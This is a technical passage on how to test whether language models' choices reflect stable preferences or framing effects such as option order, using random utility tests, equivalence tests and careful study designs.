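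If the choice still flips, a and b were probably not exactly equal. Either the position premium outweighs the 10p, or the model has a *preferential gap*, meaning that it neither ranks one courier above the other nor treats them as equals. Someone torn between two careers may have such a gap, since a slightly higher salary in one often doesn't decide the choice. Comparing a⁺ with a helps to separate the two possibilities.

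| Comparison | Exact tie, broken by position | Premium much larger than the improvement | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Flips | Flips | Flips |
| a⁺ and b | a⁺ in both orders | Usually flips | Flips |
| a⁺ and a | a⁺ in both orders | Flips | a⁺ in both orders |

One improvement may not be enough to establish a preferential gap. If b's score lies between those of a and a⁺, a premium q slightly smaller than the improvement can also produce the last column. A second improvement, a⁺⁺, can rule this out. Suppose a⁺⁺ beats a⁺ in both orders and a⁺ beats a in both orders. Each improvement then adds more than q to the score, so a⁺⁺ scores more than 2q above a. But if all three versions still flip against b, each scores within q of b, so a and a⁺⁺ can't be more than 2q apart. No single set of scores with a constant premium fits both results.

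If a constant premium does fit, the tester can use larger improvements to measure the hidden preference. Suppose the premium is 2, the model prefers a by 0.5, and every 10p off a price adds 0.1 to a courier's score. The model then chooses a in both orders once a's discount exceeds £1.50, and b once b's discount exceeds £2.50. Half the difference between these discounts is 50p, which is the money equivalent of the model's 0.5 preference for a.

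Mazeika and colleagues' example resembles this test, but its steps are too large. Raising the sum from $3,000 to $10,000 would overcome a weak preference as easily as it would break a tie. A stricter version would offer $3,100 against the car, and then $3,100 against $3,000. If the choice between the car and the money flips with presentation at both sums, but $3,100 is reliably chosen over $3,000, then the car can be exactly tied with at most one of the sums.

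Buchanan and Foster's results hint at a preferential gap, because the order of the options decided some choices that traded return against risk but none in which one portfolio was better on both. Another possible explanation is that the scores differed more in the menus with a clear winner.

### Offering a neutral answer

A tester can also let the model report a tie. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this when they retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on their country. They compared 11 countries in pairs, in both directions and three times each. GPT-4o's answers ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison.

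This looks like indifference, but it doesn't fit the idea that models express a tie by sticking to one answer. If GPT-4o had done that on the four-point scale, averaging over both directions would have given every country the same score. The ranking may reflect weak leanings that don't show up when a neutral answer is available. GPT-4o may also have learned to call all lives equal without this carrying over to its forced choices.

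A neutral answer can mean indifference or a preference that varies with the situation. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these answers in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. "Equal Preference" reports a tie, but a model that answers "Depends" may prefer truthfulness in one situation and privacy in another. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", so it would be a mistake to treat all its neutral answers as indifference.

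Mahajan and colleagues also found that some forced answers carry little information. They ranked the values twice, once from each model's abstract comparisons and once from its choices in concrete dilemmas. When they forced every answer, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of only about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and ranked the values from the remaining answers. Forced answers to comparisons that would otherwise have received a neutral answer had apparently obscured Llama's clearer preferences.

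When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations for many models fell to about zero or below. The models gave so many neutral answers that few choices were left for ranking the values. A low correlation here is therefore weak evidence about whether the remaining preferences are stable.

A model that ignores the neutral option may still have no preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model reads about an agent's preferences and says which of two bundles the agent would choose. Some pairs of bundles were incomparable given the description, so the correct answer was "can't decide". Two models almost never gave that answer, even when the description was in ordinary language, although they correctly answered all the matched questions that had a definite answer. Those questions concern someone else's preferences,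 but the same tendency could affect a model's answers about its own.

Testers could measure this reluctance by creating ties. In a design from *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a prompt can state that a user is indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted finishes. The model then has to report the user's stated preference, choose one option, or choose with "indifferent" as an allowed answer. Since the tester knows the user is indifferent, the forced choices show how the model handles a tie. If the model doesn't always give the same letter, always answering "A" is not its general way of expressing indifference.

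### Preferences that include the frame

Economists can also treat the frame as adding value to an option. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's model of shop marks, a product x has utility u(x) without a mark and u(x) + v(x) with one, where the bonus v(x) is never negative. The consumer picks the product with the highest utility.

This allows many choices to change with the frame, but not all. Cheung and Masatlioglu's main axiom, *independence of irrelevant framed alternatives*, requires that removing the mark from an unchosen product never changes the choice. If a consumer picks a when only b is marked, they must still pick a when neither is, because they chose a despite b's bonus. Two products can be marked in four ways, which gives 16 possible patterns of choice, and only six satisfy the axiom.

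For choices that vary, Cheung and Masatlioglu assume a fixed mixture of such consumers. Their test uses sums like those of Block and Marschak, with sets of marked products in place of menus. In the earlier example, a shop sells a to 70%, 45% or 10% of consumers, depending on whether neither, one or both of its rivals have marks. One of the sums gives the share of consumers whom either mark alone would draw away from a, and it comes out negative:

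0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10.

The share of a has to fall in a particular pattern as its rivals gain marks. These figures don't follow that pattern, although they look coherent because the share falls steadily. A similar failure occurs if a itself has a mark and its share drops from 80% to 65% when either rival alone gains one, and to 40% when both do.

A position effect fits this framework if coming first counts as the mark. With two options, the flip condition is the same as before, where the gap d is u(a) − u(b) and the premium q is the bonus for coming first. But two options hardly test the theory, because it then excludes only a model that always takes the second option, and a tester could accommodate even that by treating second place as the mark.

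With three options, the theory that first place simply adds value can fail. If b wins when a comes first, then b beats a even with a's bonus for being first, so a can't win when c comes first. A model that chose a in the second case would refute the theory, provided that the order of the other two options has no effect. A model that passed this test would have orderly preferences over couriers *in particular places*. Someone who wants to know which courier it prefers would still have to decide whether to count the bonus.

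### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did, and they describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". Developers train models on text by millions of authors and on feedback from many annotators, and these people hold incompatible values. A model could therefore contain several coherent points of view, with no single ranking behind all its answers. Chawla and colleagues use "preferences" only to describe behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism inside a model.

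The estimated effective number of rankings varies a great deal by topic. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads out. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 1.00 on moral dilemmas and 3.12 on jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it was 4.89 on moral dilemmas. The highest figures may be less reliable, because in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

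The important claim about framing is that the prompt changes the weights. Some prompts clearly can select a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and compared the resulting utilities. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. But these prompts ask for different people's preferences, so they pose different choice problems. It would be more surprising if a new layout or a synonym selected a different ranking.

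Given enough rankings, a mixture can describe almost any flip after the fact. The claim becomes testable if the rankings must stay the same across prompts while only their weights change. Suppose there are two, and the first has weight w_f under prompt f. If the two rankings choose x over y with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then moving from prompt f to prompt g changes the observed probability by

(w_g − w_f)(p₁ − p₂).

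The first factor is the same for every pair of options. Suppose a change of wording makes joke x 20 points more likely to beat y, and y 10 points more likely to beat z. If there are two fixed rankings, another wording that makes x 10 points more likely to beat y must also make y 5 points more likely to beat z. A clear departure from this 2:1 ratio would rule out two fixed rankings. Testing for more rankings works the same way but takes more prompts.

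### Answers without a preference behind them

Khan and colleagues take the most sceptical view, concluding that models' answers are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and not signs of stable preferences. On this view, the four-point scale produced GPT-4o's ranking of countries rather than revealing one hidden by its neutral answers.

In one study, researchers had several models answer survey questions about values and changed only the direction of the scale or whether the model replied with a number or words. Every model's answers changed significantly. The average change was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. A researcher who compared models with national cultures could therefore get a different result by reversing the scale.

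Some of Khan and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They asked models to judge cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, a variation they regard as trivial, and found that the role affected the ratings. But a manager and a coach have different reasons for liking a letter, so a difference between their ratings need not count against stable preferences.

Meaningless text provides a cleaner test. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added gibberish or false arithmetic to moral dilemmas about people of different ages, genders and wealth. The models reasoned before answering. DeepSeek V3.2's choices did not change significantly, while GPT-5.2's changed significantly for wealth but not for age or gender.

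The result for wealth doesn't fit the sceptical view well, because models already had strong preferences there. If answers depended on the prompt's surface features only where a model had no preference, gibberish should have the most effect where the model was close to 50–50. The shifts also only had to pass a 5% significance threshold, which some comparisons will do by chance, and a shift in probability doesn't necessarily reverse a choice.

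Mazeika and colleagues' results are harder to explain if the models have no preferences. They estimated the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with altered spelling and punctuation, different questions, different labels, and long software logs placed before the question. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. If the answers depended only on the surface of the prompt, a ranking estimated in English should be a poor predictor of choices in Arabic.

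These correlations describe whole sets of outcomes, some far apart in value, and the utilities average over both orders, so the correlations would stay high even if many close comparisons flipped. A model could therefore have a robust preference between $10,000 and a car but none between $3,000 and the same car, and a tester has to check for a preference separately for different pairs.

### Is it irrational to respond to a frame?

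Suppose a study shows that a model weakly prefers courier a but chooses whichever courier is presented first. People can accept this result and still disagree about whether the model has done anything wrong.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1986 that rationality requires invariance, meaning that different versions of the same problem should lead to the same preference, and that people often break this rule. An exact tie is a harmless exception, since a chooser who is indifferent between the options may as well take the first one. A random utility test would still have to record the difference in choice probabilities between frames.

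The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in his 2020 book *Frame It Again* and elsewhere that some framing effects can be rational. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out something that matters about the act.

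That defence works only if the frames draw attention to different reasons. It might apply to a courier prompt that describes either punctuality or lateness, but it doesn't apply to shuffled order or neutral labels, because neither gives a reason to hire one courier over another. The argument that wording can leak information has the same limit, because a reader can learn nothing from an order they know to be random.

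The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep only the preferences that hold under every frame, so they don't have to judge each frame. Dalton and Ghosal (2010) explain this rule in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*. Option a is unambiguously better than b, written a P* b, if the chooser never picks b when a is on the menu, whatever the frame. An option is a *weak welfare optimum* if no available option is unambiguously better than it. GPT-4o's answers suggest that $10,000 P* car and car P* $1,000, while the car and $3,000 remain unranked.

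P* cannot form a cycle if the chooser faces every menu. If a P* b, b P* c and c P* a all held, the chooser couldn't pick anything from the menu abc. But P* can leave many pairs of options unranked. Adding a frame can remove rankings but never add them, so the result depends on which frames the tester includes.

Dalton and Ghosal object that this rule can endorse a bad choice when choices change the frame. In their example, a person's state of health is the frame:

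| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | −1 |
| Smokes | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the person's wellbeing. Smoking adds 1 to wellbeing whether the person is healthy or unhealthy, so someone who takes their health as given always smokes, and smoking is unambiguously better under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. But smoking makes the person unhealthy and leaves them with a wellbeing of 0, when they would be healthy and have a wellbeing of 1 if they didn't smoke.

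### Which arguments apply to language models?

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs only choices, so a tester can apply it to a language model by using the most likely choice from each menu instead of every sampled choice. At a temperature of 1, a model gives every option some chance, so enough samples would leave nothing ranked. The proof that P* has no cycles still works, but only if the study includes menus of three or more options, because the most likely choices from pairs can form a cycle.

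Dalton and Ghosal's objection doesn't apply when a tester sends every prompt in a separate session, since one choice can't alter the next prompt. In a revised version of their paper, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) show that their ranking agrees with Bernheim and Rangel's if choices don't affect the frame and both approaches rank the options. But an agent that works through a long task often has its earlier actions in its prompt. A choice that looks best at every step could lead to a worse series of prompts, much as smoking leads to worse health. The argument requires this feedback but doesn't depend on human psychology.

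The practical argument for invariance also applies to models. Suppose a shopping agent rates two couriers equally but adds a premium worth £2 to whichever is listed first. It has booked courier a. A seller offers "1. Switch to b for a 10p fee; 2. Keep a", and the agent switches. The seller then offers a switch back to a for another 10p, again listed first, and the agent accepts. It has paid 20p and still has courier a. An agent that used position only to break exact ties would refuse the first offer, because the fee breaks the tie. A small-improvement test can therefore distinguish flips that expose an agent to such losses from harmless ones.

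Bermúdez's argument rests more heavily on human psychology, including how a description engages a person's emotions and how hard it is to keep conflicting values in view together. A language model may respond to "murder" and "sacrifice" differently because of the contexts in which those words appear in its training text. That would not show that it had weighed two sets of reasons. Agamemnon also knows that both descriptions fit the same act, whereas a model in a typical test is shown only one of them.

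A frame can also change what people experience. If someone enjoys a burger more when it is labelled "75% lean", the label has improved their meal. A model that chooses burgers for a customer can count that enjoyment as a reason. But when only the model sees the label, the customer's experience doesn't change, so this reason doesn't justify a change in the model's choice.

Bernheim and Rangel also wanted their ranking to guide judgements about what is good for the chooser. But a shopping agent chooses for someone else, so a preference that holds in every frame shows what the agent will reliably buy, which may not be what its user wants. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) similarly points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

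## How can a study tell unstable framing from incoherent preferences?

A language model can fail a random utility test because its preferences are incoherent across menus, or because something else in the prompt changed along with the menu. Choice frequencies from one set of prompts can't distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, a study can show every menu under every frame, then test the frames both separately and together.

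### Before the first request

Suppose a tester has four couriers, a, b, c and d, and four wordings of the courier prompt. The tester should first declare which prompts present the same menu and fix the number of requests, the treatment of invalid replies and the tests to run.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, worked this way with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They registered five hypotheses with decision rules and froze their test items and analysis code before taking any measurements. They then sent about 284,000 requests in one shuffled pass and repeated 15,000 of them at the end to check whether the model had changed.

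Jev's task was to sort texts into categories. Every option that Rajput and colleagues added changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival, even when the new option received at most 0.1% of the probability. This violates IIA but not necessarily random utility. For example, when they added a paraphrase of the rival, the average probability of the correct label fell from 66% to 64%. The rival's probability also fell, so both changes were consistent with regularity.

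### Placebo menus and exact repeats

The tester should include placebo menus with two, three and four copies of the same courier. A model without a position effect picks every entry equally often. Comparing the three lengths shows whether the position effect changes as the list grows. Such a change could make choices violate a RUM even when the order is shuffled. In the portfolio study, placebo results predicted choices between different options poorly, so the tester should treat them as a warning and not subtract them from the real data.

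Exact repeats of a prompt, spread over the whole study, show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. They are especially useful when a model returns probabilities directly. Jev often gave different probabilities for identical requests, and this noise makes any two conditions look more different than they are. Rajput and colleagues corrected for it with

y = Δ² − (n₁² + n₂²)/2,

where Δ is the difference in log-odds between two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the differences between two identical measurements within each condition. Each repeat difference contains the noise of two measurements, so half its square estimates the noise of one. On average, y equals the square of the real difference. For one added option, the real shifts were typically between 0.20 and 0.52 in log-odds, against noise of 0.15 to 0.17. The same formula can compare two frames.

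### Every menu under every frame

Four couriers make 11 menus: six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four. A pair has two possible orders, a menu of three has six and the menu of four has 24, which gives 12 + 24 + 24 = 60 combinations of menu and order. With four wordings, there are 240 prompts. At 2,000 answers per prompt, the study needs 480,000 queries, and the standard error of a choice share is at most √(0.25/2000), or about 0.011. With 20 answers per prompt, the study would need 4,800 queries, but the standard error could reach about 0.11.

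Rajput and colleagues paid $6.79 for about 299,000 requests. At that rate, the courier study would cost about $11, but it would cost far more with a model that reasons at length before answering.

Every order and wording must have the same weight within a menu, but menus can have different total numbers of answers. Here each pair gets 16,000 answers and the menu of four gets 192,000, which is fine because the mix of frames is the same in both. If invalid replies leave some prompts with fewer answers, the tester can calculate the shares for each prompt and then average them, so that every prompt still counts equally.

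Features of individual couriers need crossing as well. If courier a always has the longest description, the model may be choosing it for the courier or for the length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that more comparisons can't separate these two effects when every item has its own unknown value. Adding 1 to the value of every courier with a long description, and subtracting 1 from the effect of length, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In their data, even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how to separate the two. A study can separate them by showing every courier with both a short and a long description.

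Comparisons between language models also need consistent framing. Buchanan and Foster gave every model the same menus, but they put the final instruction at the end of the user's message for commercial models and at the start of the reply for open-weight ones. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models or from where the instruction appeared.

### Three sets of tests

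The tester first checks whether the frames give equal choice probabilities. For a menu of k alternatives shown under F frames, the usual statistic is

X² = Σ_f Σ_x (n_fx − n_f · p̂_x)² / (n_f · p̂_x),

where n_fx is the number of times the model chose x under frame f, n_f is the number of answers under that frame, and p̂_x is the share of x over all frames. If the true probabilities are equal, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (F − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. The approximation is poor when the model almost never picks one of the alternatives. In that case the tester can reassign the frame labels among the answers at random, many times, and count how often X² comes out as large as the observed value.

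The next step is a random utility test within each frame. A frame here combines one wording with one ordering of all four couriers, and each menu lists its couriers in that order. The four wordings and 24 orderings give 96 frames, each with 11 prompts and 22,000 answers. Because each test uses only one frame, mixing frames cannot create or hide a violation. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity within fixed wordings and orders for this reason.

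The final test pools the answers from all frames, weighting each frame equally. It applies to the model's average behaviour and can detect smaller violations because it uses more answers.

An experiment on people shows the value of doing all three. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) presented every menu in three versions, whose alternatives took low, medium or high effort to understand, and collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people. A test on the pooled data rejected random utility, but separate tests at each effort level rejected it only at medium effort. Another test rejected the hypothesis that the high-effort and low-effort choices came from the same distribution of rankings. The pooled test alone would not have shown that those two conditions differed, or that random utility failed at medium effort.

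### What each combination of results means

In this table, "equal" means the tester has shown that any differences between frames are too small to matter. Finding no difference in the first test is not enough.

| Frames | Tests within frames | Pooled test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All pass | Pass | Coherent choices and stable framing, for the frames tested |
| Equal | All pass | Fail | A small incoherence that only the larger sample can detect, or a false alarm |
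| Equal | Some fail | Pass | A false alarm, or a small violation in a frame that differs slightly from the rest |
| Equal | Some fail | Fail | Incoherent preferences, if the menus are what the tester declared |
| Differ | All pass | Pass | Coherent choices within each frame, but unstable framing |
| Differ | All pass | Fail | A flaw in the design, or too little data within frames |
| Differ | Some fail | Pass | Violations within frames that cancel out in the pool |
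| Differ | Some fail | Fail | Unstable framing, together with incoherence or a position effect that depends on list length |

When all frames pass but the pool fails, the tester should first look for a problem in the study, because coherent frames with equal weights produce a coherent pool. The weights may not have been equal, or the model may have changed during the study. If neither explains the failure, the separate tests may have missed a small violation.

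The opposite result, in which data from the individual frames fail the test but the pooled data pass, can occur even in a well-designed study, for instance when two wordings produce opposite cycles. Economists face the same problem with population data. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that a group's combined choices can fit a RUM even if every member is irrational.

Evidence of incoherent preferences is clearest when choice probabilities are equal across frames and the model fails both kinds of random utility test. If the probabilities differ across frames, a failure within one frame is harder to interpret, because a position effect can cause it even when the order of the couriers is fixed.

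### Menus of different lengths

A list of four couriers can't be presented in exactly the same way as a list of two, so the tester can only choose which features to hold constant. Each of the three main conventions for doing this has a drawback.

With **one master order**, every menu lists its couriers in the same relative order, as in the within-frame tests. If the order is a, b, c, d, removing b and c moves d from fourth place to second and puts it next to a. This design also confounds the effect of a courier with the effect of its place, since a comes first in every menu that includes it.

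With four couriers, the tester can solve the second problem by using all 24 master orders. But a fifth courier raises the number of menu-order combinations from 60 to 320, and a sixth to 1,950. For larger sets, the tester can pick a few master orders at random and use each equally often for every menu.

Randomly shuffling each list gives every courier an equal chance of appearing in each position, and it works with any number of alternatives. With long lists, however, most orders occur only once or not at all, so the tester can't run a separate test for each order. Shuffling also can't balance positions that exist only in longer lists.

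A new option's position can change its effect on the other options. After Rajput and colleagues added an option similar to the wrong label, the log-odds moved towards the correct label by 0.18 when the new option came first and by 0.10 when it came last. A study that always adds options at the end would underestimate this menu effect.

A fixed-slot design always lists all four couriers in the prompt and marks some as unavailable, so changing the menu doesn't change the length of the list or any courier's position. Every prompt also gives the same information about prices and punctuality in the market, so an extra courier can't change the model's choice by revealing what is normal. But this design requires 264 prompts per wording (11 menus in 24 arrangements) instead of 60. With four wordings, that comes to about 2.1 million queries.

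Unavailable options can also influence the choice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports such effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they were less consistent than the effects of options the models could choose. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes one possible mechanism in people, in which seeing an unavailable product can remind a chooser of a similar one that is available. A very attractive unavailable product with no close substitute draws the chooser's attention without directing it to an available one, and in the paper's example this makes every available alternative less likely to be chosen.

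Hiding the details of unavailable couriers would reduce such effects, but the prompts would then contain different information. Filling the empty slots with irrelevant options can also affect the results. When Rajput and colleagues kept the two main labels in the first two places and padded the list with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift in log-odds grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255.

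They also tried asking a separate yes/no question about each option, which made the scores almost independent of the list. But this removes the menu whose effect the tester wants to measure, and it made Jev's answers 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

Testers should use two conventions where possible, because none is neutral. A violation that appears with both master orders and fixed slots is unlikely to come from list length alone. If it appears only with master orders, list length is a plausible cause, but so is the absence of the information that the missing couriers would have provided.

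### Separating the order effect from the preference

With pairs, the tester can estimate a position effect and the model's preferences together. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each item i a score s_i and assume that the log-odds of choosing i over j are

s_i − s_j + q when i comes first, and s_i − s_j − q when i comes second.

The number q is the advantage an item gets from coming first, and it is the same for every pair. Cai and colleagues prove when the choice probabilities determine both q and the differences between scores. A chain of comparisons must connect all the items, and it must be impossible for differences in score to produce the same pattern of choices as the effect of order.

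The second condition fails, for example, if the tester only compares courier a or b with courier c or d, and always puts a or b first. Adding q to the scores of both a and b would then have the same effect as a premium of q for coming first.

To check a whole design, the tester can follow a loop of comparisons that returns to its starting item. Each step from the first-listed item to the second counts as +1, and each step the other way as −1. The premium can be estimated if at least one loop has a nonzero total. Showing a single pair in both orders is enough, because the step from a to b in the prompt "a, b" and the step back in the prompt "b, a" each count as +1, for a total of 2.

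This minimum is not enough to test coherence, because the proof assumes that consistent scores exist. For example, a model with no position effect might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 1 in log-odds. If the prompts list the pairs only as "a, b", "b, c" and "c, a", the loop has a total of 3 and the condition holds. But the estimates will be a premium of 1 and three equal scores, which fit the data perfectly even though the real cause is a cycle in the preferences, not a position effect.

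Showing every pair in both orders prevents this mistake. Four couriers then give 12 log-odds, which the model fits with only four numbers, three differences between scores and one premium. That leaves eight independent checks. Five test whether the premium is the same for all six pairs, and an uneven position effect violates them. The other three test whether the preferences add up, so that the gap between a and c equals the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, and a cycle of preferences violates these.

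If the premium varies between pairs, the tester can estimate one for each pair. The problem is more serious if position changes how the model weighs the facts. Suppose that courier a's low price adds 3 to its score when a comes first but only 1.5 when it comes second, while b's punctuality always adds 2. The log-odds in favour of a are then 1 in one order and −0.5 in the other. Averaging the two orders gives a preference of 0.25 for a, but this combines two different judgements, and the model has no single preference that remains after removing the effect of position.

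Even if the additive model is right, the tester shouldn't fit a logit model to shares averaged over both orders. Cai and colleagues prove that, for almost any scores on three or more items compared with each other, no logit model reproduces those averages exactly. With up to five items, the averages still fit a RUM, because each average rises with the difference between the two items' scores, which keeps the sum of the three probabilities around any cycle between 1 and 2.

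Choices within a single order may not fit a RUM. Suppose a, b and c have scores of 0, 2 and 4, the premium is 3, and every prompt lists the couriers in the order a, b, c. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 73% of the time, and the three probabilities sum to 2.19. The cycle comes entirely from the premium, so failing to fit a RUM within one order doesn't show that the scores are incoherent.

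### Choosers who follow the frame

Economists have another way to find preferences behind a framing effect, designed for cases where each person chooses only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

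Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
- Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction.

The 40% who opt in would then also share their data under the other policy, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the first. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or about 53%, of them prefer to share. In general, if p₀ and p₁ are the lower and higher shares, the proportion of consistent people who prefer the option is

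p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

The other 25% follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share their data could therefore be from 40% to 65%. If some people do the opposite of what the frame encourages, the 53% becomes a lower limit on the proportion of consistent people who prefer to share, and the range for all customers widens to 5% to 100%.

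A tester who simulates many customers, each with a different background in the prompt, can often avoid these assumptions. At a temperature of 0, the tester can show each customer both frames in separate sessions and count how many switch in each direction. Goldin and Reck point out that people's answers may depend on which frame they see first, but separate sessions remove that problem for a language model.

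The formula is less suitable for one language model that answers the same prompt many times, because the shares of its answers come from random draws, not from customers with different preferences. In the earlier example, with a preference of 2 for courier a and a position premium of 5, the model picks a in 99.9% of its answers in one order and 4.7% in the other. Goldin and Reck's formula gives 98% for a, but removing the premium from the log-odds gives 88%. When the premium is large, the formula roughly doubles the preference in log-odds.

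### Many tests and small violations

With 96 tests at the 5% level, up to five false rejections would be unsurprising even if every frame fitted a RUM. The Holm correction, which Rajput and colleagues used for their main hypothesis, limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The correction remains valid when tests share data, as they do here because the prompt "a, b" belongs to 12 of the 24 master orders. Each test needs many thousands of bootstrap samples to measure p-values as small as 0.05/96, or about 0.0005.

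The correction makes real violations harder to find. As a rough guide, suppose a single regularity check compares the probability of a on two menus, with 2,000 answers to each and probabilities near 50%. Without a correction, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a violation of about 4 percentage points. At the strictest Holm threshold, the violation must be about 6.5 points for the same chance of detection. The pooled test, with 16,000 answers for a pair and 48,000 for a menu of three, can detect a violation of just over 1 point. All 96 separate tests could therefore miss a small incoherence that the pooled test detects.

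The full random utility test combines many inequalities, so the tester should estimate its power by simulation. The tester invents a model with a violation large enough to matter, generates its answers to all 240 prompts, and runs the whole analysis on them, repeating this several hundred times with new answers. If the analysis usually misses the violation, a pass on the real data will be little evidence against a violation of that size.

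### Showing that a frame makes no difference

A test may find no framing effect because it has too little data. With 20 answers per frame, a tester would miss a change from 50% to 70% about three times out of four. If such a result counted as framing invariance, smaller studies would be more likely to report invariance wrongly.

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual null hypothesis of no difference. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The test rejects it if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.

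Rajput and colleagues tested whether unrelated questions in the same request affected Jev's choices, using an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. With up to 128 extra questions, the average probability changed by less than 0.06 points and every interval lay within 0.13 points of zero, which is good evidence of equivalence on average.

The courier study couldn't meet a margin of 2 points with single prompts. With 2,000 answers in each of two frames and probabilities near 50%, the interval extends 2.6 points to either side of the observed difference, so it would cross the margin even if the observed difference were zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the frames are truly equal, the tester needs about 10,700 answers per frame. With a margin of 5 points, about 1,700 per frame are enough.

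The right margin depends on how much a framing effect could distort the random utility test. If invalid replies change a wording's weight by 10 percentage points between two menus, and the wording changes the choice probability by 5 points, the pooled comparison is wrong by at most half a point. A tester looking for violations of several points could accept that error.

A study can claim invariance for a whole set of frames only if every comparison in the set passes. This requires no Holm correction, but the study needs more data because ten independent comparisons that each have an 80% chance of passing will all pass only 11% of the time.

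Frames can push different choices in opposite directions, so an average difference near zero does not show that framing has no effect. When Rajput and colleagues added an option similar to the correct label, the average shift in log-odds was 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.035. They describe this as a failure to reject the hypothesis of no average shift, not as evidence of equivalence. On individual items, the same kind of option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.26 to 0.31. Their equivalence test for extra questions therefore also required the typical change per item to stay within a limit, and a test of framing should do the same for each menu.
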